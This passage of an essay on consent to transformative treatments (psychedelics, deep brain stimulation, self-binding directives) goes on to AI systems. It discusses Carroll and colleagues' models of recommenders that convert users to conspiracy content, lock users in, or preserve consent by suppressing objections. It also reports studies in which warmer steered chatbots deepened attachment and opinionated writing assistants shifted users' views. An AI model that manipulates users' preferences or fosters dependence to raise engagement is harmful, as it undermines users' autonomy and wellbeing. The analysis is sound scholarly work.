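Neitzke-Spruill and colleagues argue that how well informed a person thinks she was matters more to consent in practice than whether she met Paul's standard of rational choice. This is only partly convincing. Someone who feels that the organisers withheld information has a serious complaint, but someone who feels well informed may not know what they left out. Patients who started SSRIs before the warnings about lasting sexual problems could have felt well informed. The retreat participants also answered afterwards, when many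 had already changed.

### Is the session what changes people?

*The trip is not the transformation* (Caporuscio, 2026) gives a different reason to doubt that psychedelics invalidate consent. Caporuscio thinks the session is usually an epiphany in which patients see their lives in a new way. Lasting change then depends on what they do about it over the following weeks, with a clear head. She compares this to falling in love, which takes a first conversation, a dinner and a decision to call again. If she is right, patients who consent to the treatment still decide how to live afterwards, and their consent is meaningful.

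Caporuscio cites a study of ayahuasca retreats in which friends and family did not observe the inner transformation participants described. One of the 26 interviewees fits this account. She came home with useful insights, went straight back to "business as usual", and thought she had not given her life space to change. But observers sometimes notice a difference. Kious and colleagues mention a 2006 psilocybin experiment in which people who knew the participants rated their behaviour as improved up to two months later.

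Choices made with a clear head can also depend on what happened in the session. A woman who turns down a drink because alcohol no longer interests her may be acting on a preference the drug gave her. Villiger adds that patients may stay unusually suggestible for some time afterward. Caporuscio's reply therefore works better for someone who discovers a new possibility and must decide whether to pursue it than for someone who finds that an old desire has gone.

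### How much must a patient understand?

The argument also depends on how much understanding informed consent requires. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, answers by separating two purposes of consent. One is to prevent anyone from treating a patient without her permission, and the other is to help her choose the treatment that best fits her values.

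Jacobs thinks a psychedelic patient can give permission because people can authorise things they understand very little about. Suppose someone pays $20 to roll a die without knowing how many sides it has or what surprise she will win if she rolls a one. Her choice may be foolish, but she has still authorised the bet. Medicine requires more understanding than gambling, and Jacobs thinks a fuller consent process like Smith and Sisti's generally provides enough for valid permission.

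But he doesn't think a patient can know that the treatment fits her values. He describes a trial of psilocybin for people who had smoked for decades, averaged 18 cigarettes a day and had already tried to quit about seven times. They had agreed to a treatment for smoking, but looking back, they often ranked quitting among the trial's least important effects.

Jacobs argues that if informed consent to the treatment is impossible, doctors cannot have a duty to obtain it, so he does not conclude that the treatment is unethical. Doctors must still get permission, disclose what they know and avoid overselling the treatment. They should also make clear that the patient is taking a leap of faith, perhaps by calling her decision a "reflective commitment" instead of informed consent.

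Kious and colleagues reply that this standard would rule out far too much. Nobody fully knows beforehand what it will be like to take an antidepressant, live with a brain stimulator or lose a leg, yet doctors accept consent to all three. They argue that a patient needs adequate rather than complete understanding, and that a reasonable person would not demand to know exactly how a treatment will feel or affect her values, because no doctor could tell her.

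Kious and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells her patient everything she knows about a new diabetes drug. Neither of them has any reason to suspect that the supply is contaminated, and the drug poisons him. Kious and colleagues say that his consent was still valid and informed. The example shows that the doctor did nothing wrong, but it is less clear that the patient was well informed, since he did not know the fact that mattered most. The case also differs from psilocybin because a doctor offering psilocybin knows that it may change her patient's values and can warn him.

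Their reply about changing values is stronger. A patient can use her current values to decide whether to risk acquiring different ones. One of the three has no interest in ever taking a psychedelic, mainly because they like their present values and think psychedelics would shift those values in an unwelcome direction. This seems a sensible way to decide, and it doesn't require knowing what the new values would feel like.

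Consent does require some idea of what the change is likely to be. If psilocybin were as likely to make people cruel as kind, and doctors could say nothing more, a patient would have much less to base a decision on. Doctors can say more, so Jacobs seems too pessimistic about fitting the choice to a patient's values. But his example of the smokers shows how poorly the choice can match those values when the consent discussion covers only the symptom.

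### What earlier patients can tell a new one

Villiger points out that earlier patients' accounts can help a new patient recognise the loss of her sense of self when it happens, so that it doesn't take her completely by surprise. The accounts can't let her imagine the experience, but they can show how it contributed to other people's recovery. Glowing accounts may raise her expectations and so shape her session, which is one reason Kious and colleagues want patients to hear from people with a wide range of outcomes, including disappointing ones.

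Jacobs sees a limit to relying on former patients' reports, because they judge the treatment by the values they have after it. In Paul's best-known thought experiment, a person has the chance to become a vampire, and Jacobs remarks that a regret rate of zero among vampires would not be very reassuring.

Statistics have a similar limit, but some philosophers think they are enough for a rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* presents a thought experiment in which everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience they cannot describe. It seems rational to look, even though you don't know what you will see.

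Paul objects that someone who chooses in this way isn't basing her choice on what the experience is like, and is relying on other people's valuations when she should supply her own. This objection is somewhat persuasive for parenthood but less so for medicine, where a patient who chooses chemotherapy because of its survival rates has still made her own decision. Paul also allows what she calls reflective replacement, in which a person knowingly substitutes scientific evidence for her imagination. For example, someone who has never tried heroin can rationally refuse it because the evidence clearly shows that it would make her life worse.

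An invented example shows how much the evidence can do. Suppose that of every 100 depressed patients who have a treatment, 30 recover who would otherwise have stayed ill, and five acquire values they would earlier have rejected. Let B be how good recovery would be for a patient and H how bad the unwelcome change would be, both judged by her present values. Ignoring other effects, the treatment is a good bet if

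0.30 × B > 0.05 × H

which means that H must be less than six times B. The patient doesn't have to know what the new values would feel like. She only has to judge whether acquiring them would be more than six times as bad as recovery would be good. If she has been severely depressed for years, she may find that easy to answer.

But the averages may not apply to her. Suppose ten of the 100 patients were devoutly religious, and three of the five unwelcome changes happened to them. Their risk is 30%, while the risk for the other 90 is about 2%. If religious patients recover as often as the rest, the treatment is a good bet for a devout patient only if recovery would help her more than the change would harm her. The philosopher Sarah Moss, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that someone who can't rule out belonging to an exceptional group doesn't know her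 own chances. Psychedelic trials often have too few patients to identify such groups.

### Wanting to leave a bad state

Villiger thinks many patients can give informed consent because of what they know about their lives now. He contrasts them with Paul's example of a saxophonist who has been blind from birth and is considering surgery that would let him see. The saxophonist's music and way of life have grown out of his blindness, and he likes them. He could gain a great deal from the operation, but he could also lose what he most values.

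A severely depressed patient, by contrast, wants to escape from the way she sees the world. Villiger borrows from Rachel McKinnon's work on gender transition. Many trans people know from experience that they will almost certainly be unhappy if they do not transition. They may not know how likely they are to be happy if they do. But they have little to lose and a lot to gain, so McKinnon argues that transition is a rational choice.

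This reasoning works only if the treatment often helps and seldom makes things worse. Villiger cites a meta-analysis in which 57% of patients responded to psychedelic therapy and 45% reached remission. He also reports that only 0.9% of participants had negative symptoms after their sessions in each of two groups, 250 people at Johns Hopkins University and 110 at a Swiss laboratory. He limits his conclusion to patients like those in the trials, treated under similarly careful conditions, which excludes people with psychotic or bipolar disorders.

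These harm figures leave out much of what the argument is about, because they might not include a woman who became colder towards her family but had no symptoms. Jacobs cites an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies in which 18% of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5% said for the worse. Relationships improved for 25% and got worse for 7%. Most people who noticed a change liked it, but on these figures unwelcome changes of values were more than five times as common as the negative symptoms that Villiger counts.

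Jacobs and Villiger also disagree about what the patient wants. Jacobs says that depressed patients would call the treatment a success if their symptoms lifted, whether or not anything else about them changed. Villiger replies that depression affects a person's whole outlook, so recovery itself is a personal transformation. Villiger is right, but a patient who wants to recover doesn't necessarily want the other changes that come with recovery. Jacobs mentions a lasting switch to vegetarianism after psilocybin, and Kramer's patient Sam lost his taste for pornography as his depression lifted. A patient's wish to recover is a good reason to accept some risk of such changes, if someone has told her about them.

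The reply is strongest when other treatments have failed. A patient who has not yet tried an ordinary antidepressant or psychotherapy may have another option whose effects are easier for her to foresee. Depression can also make the present seem more hopeless than it is, so that almost any alternative looks attractive. Kious and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that in severe depression the values behind a patient's consent may not really be her own.

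### People with no bad state to leave

A healthy person is more like the saxophonist. If she takes psilocybin and nothing changes, she still has a life she likes, but if her values change, she could lose something that matters to her. For her, B in the inequality above has to stand for something like becoming more open or finding life more meaningful, rather than recovery, and she may not be able to tell beforehand how much that would be worth to her. The comparison was easy for the depressed patient, but for her both sides of it are uncertain.

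Most users of AI systems are probably in this position. The man who wanted help with his divorce letters was not trying to escape his views on politics or work, so Villiger's reasoning would not show that he gave informed consent to changing them when he agreed to use the chatbot.

We can't learn much about healthy people from the retreat interviews, since 19 of the 26 participants had gone partly to treat problems such as depression, trauma or addiction. The smokers are an intermediate case. Villiger doubts that most smokers suffer enough for his argument to cover them, and recommends trying more predictable treatments first. He cites how little the smokers in the psilocybin trial valued quitting afterwards. But their priorities may have changed during the trial, and people who had tried to quit seven times were presumably quite bothered by their smoking.

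Healthy people can have a good reason to accept a transformative experience if they want a particular change. Kious and colleagues give the example of a man who doesn't care much about his health but wants to, and so does things that will make him care more. He has endorsed the change in advance, and he can ask how often people who do these things come to care more about their health, and what else tends to change in them. Someone who is only curious about who she might become can also authorise the experience, but she has no particular change in mind to check the evidence against.

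## Whose judgement counts when the person before and after disagree?

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had started DBS three years earlier. Stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors changed the settings, his mood and judgement returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No intermediate setting controlled these symptoms while keeping him mentally competent.

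The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, lucid but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. When the stimulation was off, his doctors considered him competent to decide. In that state he chose the stimulation and the ward, and he entered the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment he had requested.

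The patient's consent was in some ways unusually good. He had lived in both states, so he did not have to guess what either would be like, although people may remember their own mania imperfectly. He also had the capacity to decide and knew the alternatives. His doctors therefore had permission to turn up the current and admit him, and nobody else was better placed to make that choice.

But his consent did not settle what the doctors should do if he objected while manic. Suppose that after a month he demanded to go home with the stimulator on. He would be asking to keep the stimulation without the ward stay he had accepted along with it, and his agreement to that stay when lucid would be a good reason to refuse. If he instead asked them to turn the current down, this would not be a valid withdrawal of consent, because he lacked capacity. It would still be wrong to ignore him, because the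 doctors could turn the current down and, once he was lucid, ask whether he agreed.

His doctors would have reason anyway to ask him from time to time whether he stood by his choice. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, add that the margin between too little stimulation and too much had narrowed as his disease progressed. If it progressed further, he might end up both manic and immobile, which he had not chosen. They also note that patients can stop taking a pill on their own but depend largely on a doctor to change a stimulator. He could therefore make little use of his right to change his mind unless somebody regularly gave him the chance.

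### Approval that the treatment produces

If the manic man had called this the best decision of his life, his doctors could not have taken much reassurance from it, because mania makes many things seem wonderful. The patient in Thomson's interviews who phoned people at all hours was delighted with himself until his neurologist changed the settings.

People's approval of a treatment afterwards is evidence in its favor only if they are more likely to approve when it has helped them than when it hasn't. If a drug's only effect were to make people glad they took it, everyone who took it would approve, but their approval would not be evidence that it was good for them. Suppose 90% of people who are helped by a treatment approve of it, compared with 30% of those who are harmed. Approval is then three times as likely after help as after harm, so it is fairly good evidence. If the treatment also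 makes people easier to please, and 85% of those who are harmed approve too, approval is hardly evidence at all.

Psychiatrists have relied on later approval to justify treating people against their will. Under what Alan Stone called the "thank you" theory, a patient who refuses hospital admission will come to see that she needed it, and may even be grateful that doctors overruled her. Beck and Golowka (1988), in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's “thank you” theory*, re-interviewed 60 state hospital patients at discharge. Nearly two-thirds were involuntary patients who had doubted the value of being there, and 15 of these had come to see it as helpful. The sample was probably biased in the theory's favour, because patients who had done well were more likely to get a second interview.

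*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* reports a larger test, in which researchers interviewed 433 patients at two American hospitals within two days of admission, and 270 of them again after they had gone home. Of 64 patients who had said at admission that they did not need to be in hospital, 33 later said that they had needed it. Only nine of the 198 who had said they needed to be there later changed their minds.

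The researchers considered whether patients had simply cheered up. If so, they should have remembered the whole admission more kindly, but their ratings of how fairly people had treated them and how much coercion they had faced did not improve. This makes it less likely that treatment had made patients more approving in general. A narrower influence is still possible, since hospital staff may spend weeks telling patients that they are ill, and some patients may adopt that view.

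The results also give little support to the "thank you" part of the theory. Among patients who had doubted that they needed hospital, 44% of those who felt coerced changed their minds, compared with 72% of those who did not feel coerced. Even patients who concluded that they had needed treatment did not seem grateful for the coercion. Of the involuntary patients who had denied needing hospital, 61% still denied it afterwards.

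The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom the researchers quote, says only that if a reasonable number of patients come to approve of treatment they had refused, doctors may have been right not to give such refusals too much weight. The approval doesn't cancel the refusal, and a patient who agrees that she needed treatment can still resent how she got it. This seems right. It also means that the patients who kept objecting are part of the evidence, because if all 64 had come to approve, we would have more reason to wonder what the hospital had done to them.

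Manipulation can produce gratitude much more reliably. A cult that cuts a recruit off from her family and deprives her of sleep may end up with a sincerely thankful member. Nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how options are presented, raise a milder form of this problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein and L. A. Paul later raised the worry that if a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, she may approve of the nudge only because her values have changed. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses this worry.

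Carroll and colleagues report Pettigrew's remedy of requiring that the person judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Her overall judgement can give some weight to what she has valued or will value at other times, as well as to her current tastes. For example, a teenager who hates practising the piano may grant that his adult opinion should count for something. The cult fails this test if the recruit would have been appalled at the start, but much education would also fail if the student begins by despising what she later learns to love.

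### Promises that outlast their reasons

Prior endorsement avoids the problem of manufactured gratitude, because the treatment cannot have caused approval given before it began. But it can hold someone to their earlier judgement even when they have changed for good reasons.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to consent to revoking the document.

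Many readers feel that the nobleman's wife should keep her promise to the young man. But suppose he had firmly believed in serfdom when he was young, had signed a document keeping the peasants off the land forever, and had later come to see them as his equals. Hardly anyone would want his wife to hold him to that document. The two stories have the same structure, so a judgement isn't better just because it came earlier, and our sympathy must come largely from what the nobleman believes at each age and how he came to change his mind.

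A self-binding directive works on the same principle, though for a shorter time. A psychiatric patient writes, while well, that clinicians should treat her in a future episode even if she refuses. Gergel, Das and colleagues write in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021) that people have promoted these directives since the 1970s to limit the damage when treatment comes too late, and that some places in Europe, North America and Australasia now provide for them in law. Supporters say the directives give patients more control over their care, according to King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* (2023). The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, however, rejects the idea of impaired capacity and wants to abolish involuntary treatment.

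Until recently, few researchers had asked patients for their views on this. Gergel and colleagues used a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Respondents were asked whether a person's advance care plan should be followed even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness. Of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77% thought this was a good idea, 13% were unsure and 10% were against it.

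The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave.

| Reason | Supporters (463) | Unsure (37) | Opponents (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Thinking is still valid when unwell | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical worries about writing or applying a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |

One supporter, "looking back", agreed with the idea but admitted having held very different views when last detained, and concluded, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon."

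This is impressive support, but the survey had a response rate of under 6%, and the question began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea. Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so the results mostly record the opinions of people at the time they would bind their future selves. The same people might answer differently while being physically restrained. Many respondents did have relevant experience, as about a third had been legally detained at some point, including 36% of supporters and 25% of opponents.

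The opponents also have a point, because clinicians may find it hard to tell why a patient is refusing a drug. She may be manic, or the drug may have made her miserable last time and she never updated her directive. The difficulty is greatest early in an episode, when treatment could prevent the most harm but the patient may still have capacity. Gergel and colleagues identify this as the main concern that has hindered the use of directives.

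Even so, directives are easier to defend than the nobleman's document. A patient with bipolar disorder usually recovers from an episode and can then revoke her directive. The nobleman's change is permanent, and nothing suggests that he has lost the ability to think. The Dutch patient's case falls between the two. He had lost capacity, as a manic patient may, but the treatment he had authorised kept him from regaining it.

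### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues model the disagreement between earlier and later selves mathematically. In their model, each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, a rule that scores everything the AI system might do. A person in one state can also score what happens to him in another, so Bob can object today to something he would enjoy next year.

Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can either show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone, which lets him return to his original views. Original Bob scores the content at −100 and being left alone at +10, while converted Bob scores them at +100 and −100.

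Everything then depends on whose scores the system adds up. Over three steps the totals are:

| Whose scores count | Leave Bob alone | Show him the content every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | +30 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +30 | +300 |
| Bob as he was at the start | +30 | −300 |

In the first row, the system loses 100 points by converting Bob and then gains 100 at each of the next two steps. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time do something close to this, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Over only two steps, converting Bob would score 0 and leaving him alone would score 20, so a system that planned only that far ahead would leave him alone. But short planning encourages other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which gets attention at once and loses the user's trust only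 later.

Scoring everything by Bob's final state, which makes the "thank you" theory a training objective, is worse because it ignores his original objection. Even if the system acts only once, it scores 100 for converting him and 10 for not converting him.

Using Bob's initial scores protects him in this example, but only because he had not yet been converted when he started using the system. If a friend had converted him the week before, his initial scores would favor the content by +300 to −300. The system would keep showing it to him, and if he began to doubt it, the best policy by those scores would be to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Asking Bob again every month might not help, because a converted Bob would ask for more of the same content. Carroll and colleagues also give the more realistic example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially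 endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that served Charlie's initial preferences would encourage these ways of thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

An AI system that serves a person's initial self may still change him. Carroll and colleagues adapt another of Parfit's examples, about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it. An assistant that maximised his initial scores would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would by then be scoring every day at −10.

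Always following the original person's judgement would protect Bob, but it would also rule out influence that many people would accept. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want while she is tired. Once she is energised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she will be tired again. Most people would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories, and many would let the trainer nudge Diana, but her scores are identical to Bob's, so a formula that uses only the scores can't treat the two cases differently. The cases differ in whether the content is true, whether the exercise does Diana good, and how the system changes each person's mind.

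### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that doesn't require choosing between selves. They call a policy π *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total score that the person in state θ would give a policy, π_noop is again the policy of doing nothing, and a state is reachable if some policy could bring it about. The condition requires every self the person could become to judge the influence at least as good as no influence. This extends Pettigrew's test from two points in time to all the person's possible selves.

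The rule does permit some influence. In another of their examples, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career Taylor ended up in, but the undecided Taylor and both future Taylors agree that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

For Bob, however, the rule permits only leaving him alone, since original Bob objects to the content. The same is true for Diana, who stays on the couch. One dissenting self is enough to block a policy, even if that self never exists. If a system could turn a pupil into someone who despised learning, that imaginary pupil would have a veto over teaching the real one. Giving a veto to a person who could come about only through mistreatment seems odd, but excluding him would mean deciding which changes are legitimate, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

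The rule also favours doing nothing, which may not be justified. For a depressed person, doing nothing may mean another year of depression. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows influence that people would probably object to or is too cautious to be practical. They suggest that if the rule leaves a system with nothing useful to do, its designers should ask whether to build it.

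### A permission is not a score

All eight objectives start from how much each self likes or dislikes what happens. If original Bob's refusal is counted as a score of −100, two later scores of +100 can outweigh it. But no amount of later enjoyment can outweigh his refusal if it means he has withheld permission. In the same way, a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the patient will be twice as pleased afterwards as she is upset now.

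Adding up scores can even override a preference that both selves share. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person's first self gives being left alone a score of 5 and being influenced a score of 0. Influence produces a second self who is more enthusiastic about everything, and who gives being left alone a 25 and further influence a 20. Both selves prefer to be left alone, but a system that adds up scores as it goes will influence the person anyway, because the second self gives higher scores. This is similar to keeping a patient elated because elated people rate their days more highly.

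Changing the scores wouldn't settle the disagreement. Original Bob might multiply his −100 until no later pleasure could outweigh it, but converted Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and so on without end. Permission avoids this contest because it doesn't depend on how strongly anyone feels, so a mild "no" is enough to withhold it.

A person can also withdraw permission. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, may change her mind without having to show that her new preference is stronger or wiser than her old one. This is a serious limit on prior consent, and it is useful because it lets people out of agreements that no longer suit them. But it protects them only if they can still tell that they want to get out. An influence that removes the wish to withdraw leaves the permission in place. It would therefore be a mistake to reward an AI system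 for keeping its users' consent, since it could do so either by treating them well or by making them unlikely to object.

### Asking with the device on and off

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) gives doctors an unusual way to investigate such disagreements. By switching the stimulator on or off, they can bring back something close to the patient's other self and ask what the patient wants in that state. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) proposes doing this whenever a patient with a stimulator has to make a treatment decision.

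According to Meier and D'Sa, stimulation can take away a patient's capacity to decide, as it did with the Dutch patient, or restore it. In an invented example, Margaret has epilepsy and can follow a complicated explanation only with her stimulator on, because otherwise she has seizures. If a patient seems to lack capacity, Meier and D'Sa want clinicians to try the opposite setting before concluding that she can't choose for herself. They base this on the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, which requires all practicable steps to help a person decide.

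Stimulation may also change what a patient chooses even though she has capacity in both states. Meier and D'Sa give the example of Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. One operation would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer, and a harder one would try to remove it. When her stimulator is on, her mood is low and she finds the risks and recovery of the harder operation unacceptable, but when it is off, she feels confident that she can manage them. Meier and D'Sa describe five ways to deal with this on/off discrepancy.

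The doctors could follow the choice she makes in her usual state. If the stimulator is normally on, they would do the simpler operation. She would probably live with the result in the same state in which she chose it, unless the stimulator's settings later had to change.

They could instead follow her latest decision, as doctors often do. This gives her the most time to think and gather information, but the answer could depend on which appointment happened to come last. In Ruth's case, the device was off during the second consultation, so she would have the harder operation.

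Following her earliest decision would reverse that result, but with no better justification. It would also give her the least time to reflect, and it would require changing the law, because an earlier decision does not currently bind a patient who still has capacity.

The fourth strategy is to have Ruth respond in each state to the reasons she gave in the other. The doctors write down her reasons word for word in one state, change the stimulation setting, wait for it to take effect and ask her again. They show her what she said before only after she has answered, then ask whether it changes her mind. This strategy would probably reveal the most. If Ruth reads that she had found the recovery "intolerable", she may recognise her low mood in the word, or she may remember a real fear that she had pushed aside. But she always reads the notes in one state or the other, so to be fair the doctors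 would have to switch back and repeat the process. If she still disagreed with herself, she would have no neutral state from which to decide. Patients also tend to fit the effects of stimulation into a story that makes sense to them. A relative might notice what Ruth can't, but since she has capacity, the doctors would need her consent to involve one.

Lastly, the doctors could redesign the options until she makes the same choice in both states. They might offer her more help at home after the harder operation. This is the most attractive solution when it is possible, but the doctors can only offer what is medically feasible, and they could remove her disagreement by leaving her only one real option.

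Meier and D'Sa do not choose between the five options, because they think the choice depends on disputed theories of the self. For a decision as serious as Ruth's, the fourth option seems worth the trouble even if it doesn't produce agreement, because she would at least decide knowing that her mood was affecting her answer. For a minor procedure it would be excessive. Doctors may recommend the check but not require it, and a patient with capacity who refuses to have her stimulator switched off keeps her right to decide.

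The method has medical limits too. The effects of stimulation can take up to a few hours to wear off, depending on where the electrodes are. Switching off a stimulator that treats a psychiatric disorder may cause extreme distress or put the patient in danger. Some short-acting drugs, such as methylphenidate, would allow a similar check, but many psychiatric drugs take too long to leave the body and may cause withdrawal symptoms when they do. Psychosurgery doesn't allow this check because it destroys brain tissue.

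Even with DBS, switching off the current does not bring back the person who signed the original consent form. Surgery leaves scars in the brain, and long stimulation may cause changes that persist after it stops. Meier and D'Sa want patients to be told before implantation that the device may affect their later medical decisions, and that their ability to return to their earlier state could shrink over time. The disease will also have progressed. Ruth remembers the first consultation, so when she considers the harder operation with her stimulator off, she knows how frightening it seemed with the stimulator on. She also knows that she will probably have to recover from it with the stimulator on.

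## How do AI systems change the people who use them?

Ruth's doctors can switch off her stimulator and ask her again what she wants, but closing the app does not return the man who spent eight months talking to a chatbot to how he was before. Researchers therefore have to measure the influence of AI systems by comparing groups of people who use one system with groups who use a different one or none.

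### People drift anyway

A comparison group matters because people change their minds even without AI. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in details such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 of these choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. The researchers analysed answers from the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, these people changed their answer to the same question between 6% and 20% of the time, most often on the hardest questions.

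Carelessness explains only some of this. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and the models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to consider fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random.

Suppose people discuss kidney allocation with a chatbot for two weeks and change 15% of their answers. If a similar group without the chatbot changes 12%, only the extra three percentage points are evidence of influence, and nobody could tell which answers the chatbot had changed. The man's new view about whether to go on working may be one he would have reached anyway.

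People's judgments can also drift in a particular direction. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They started with a small bias, which disappeared with practice before they saw any AI answers. They then saw a biased AI system's answers and switched their own on about a third of the trials where it disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% where it agreed. The experiment measured perception over a few hundred trials, which is very different from measuring changes in someone's views on politics or work.

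### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test so far of how a friendly chatbot affects its users. The test consisted of two trials with 3,534 British adults. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Together, the trials measured attachment, preferences, beliefs and mental health, but not character.

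The researchers wanted to vary the chatbot's warmth as a pharmacologist varies a dose. They used Llama 3.1, a language model whose internal workings are open to modification. Such a model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers, which can be written h. From pairs of warm and cold replies, the researchers trained another list, v, so that adding it to h made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made cold ones more likely. The chatbot then ran on

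h′ = h + λv

with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model was unaltered. At the positive settings, which Kirk and colleagues call relationship-seeking, it joked, professed feelings and experiences of its own, and showed an interest in getting closer to the user. At the negative settings it was formal and distant. An instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. When simulated users asked the steered model to change its manner, it hardly did.

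Within each trial, participants were randomly assigned a level of chatbot warmth, a topic (personal matters or UK policy), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. They were not randomly assigned to the trials themselves, so comparisons between levels of warmth are stronger evidence than comparisons between four weeks of use and one session.

In the first session, people found the warm, relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points because people found the warm chatbots less engaging than at first and the cold ones more engaging. They never found the warm chatbots more helpful than the cold ones.

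Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Sadness was six points higher with the warm chatbots. It rose over the month in every group, and faster with the warmer versions. Much of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Meanwhile, their sense that the chatbot understood them fell, again faster with the warmer versions.

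Because people can say they are sad when they aren't, the researchers also let participants take extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high after a month as after one session. But on average, participants said goodbye to warm and cold chatbots about equally often, so politeness or habit may explain some of the goodbyes.

Four weeks with a warm chatbot also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100 after adjusting for their initial inclination. A single session had no detectable effect a month later. This change in preference is awkward because people came to want more of the thing that had changed them. People who had used a warm chatbot for a month were also more likely to think that AI systems really are conscious, by about five points, although most participants still thought they are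 not.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because people are put off by a machine that gushes about its life experiences. A company could therefore make users more attached to an overbearing companion by toning it down. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and put the typical 2025 model at about 0.28, not far below the 0.5 setting that had the strongest effects.

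After a month, the warm and cold chatbot groups had the same emotional health, and their social health differed by a nonsignificant 0.04 standard deviations. The warm chatbots lifted people's mood more after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

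Averages hide differences between individuals. Almost a quarter of participants came to like the chatbot less but became sadder to part from it, a pattern that resembles the early stages of dependence. Some people would fit this pattern by chance, so the difference between groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For every 11 people given a warm chatbot that discussed personal matters instead of a cold one that discussed policy, about one more did.

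All the participants had given informed consent. They also had a button for reporting harm, weekly educational material and, at the end, an explanation of the research with advice about relationships with AI. Consent did not stop them from becoming attached, just as consent to surgery does not prevent infection. Ninety-three per cent said they had enjoyed the study, but its results showed that enjoyment was a poor guide to benefit.

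The four-week trial ended with the last conversation, so nobody knows how long the attachment lasted. A month may also be too short to see the full attachment. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a one-month study of people who already had AI companions. Their responses to a plain research chatbot did not begin to resemble their responses to their own companions until the third week.

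### Biased writing assistants

An AI system can change people's opinions even if they aren't attached to it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected what people wrote, and a survey after this single post showed that their own attitudes had shifted too.

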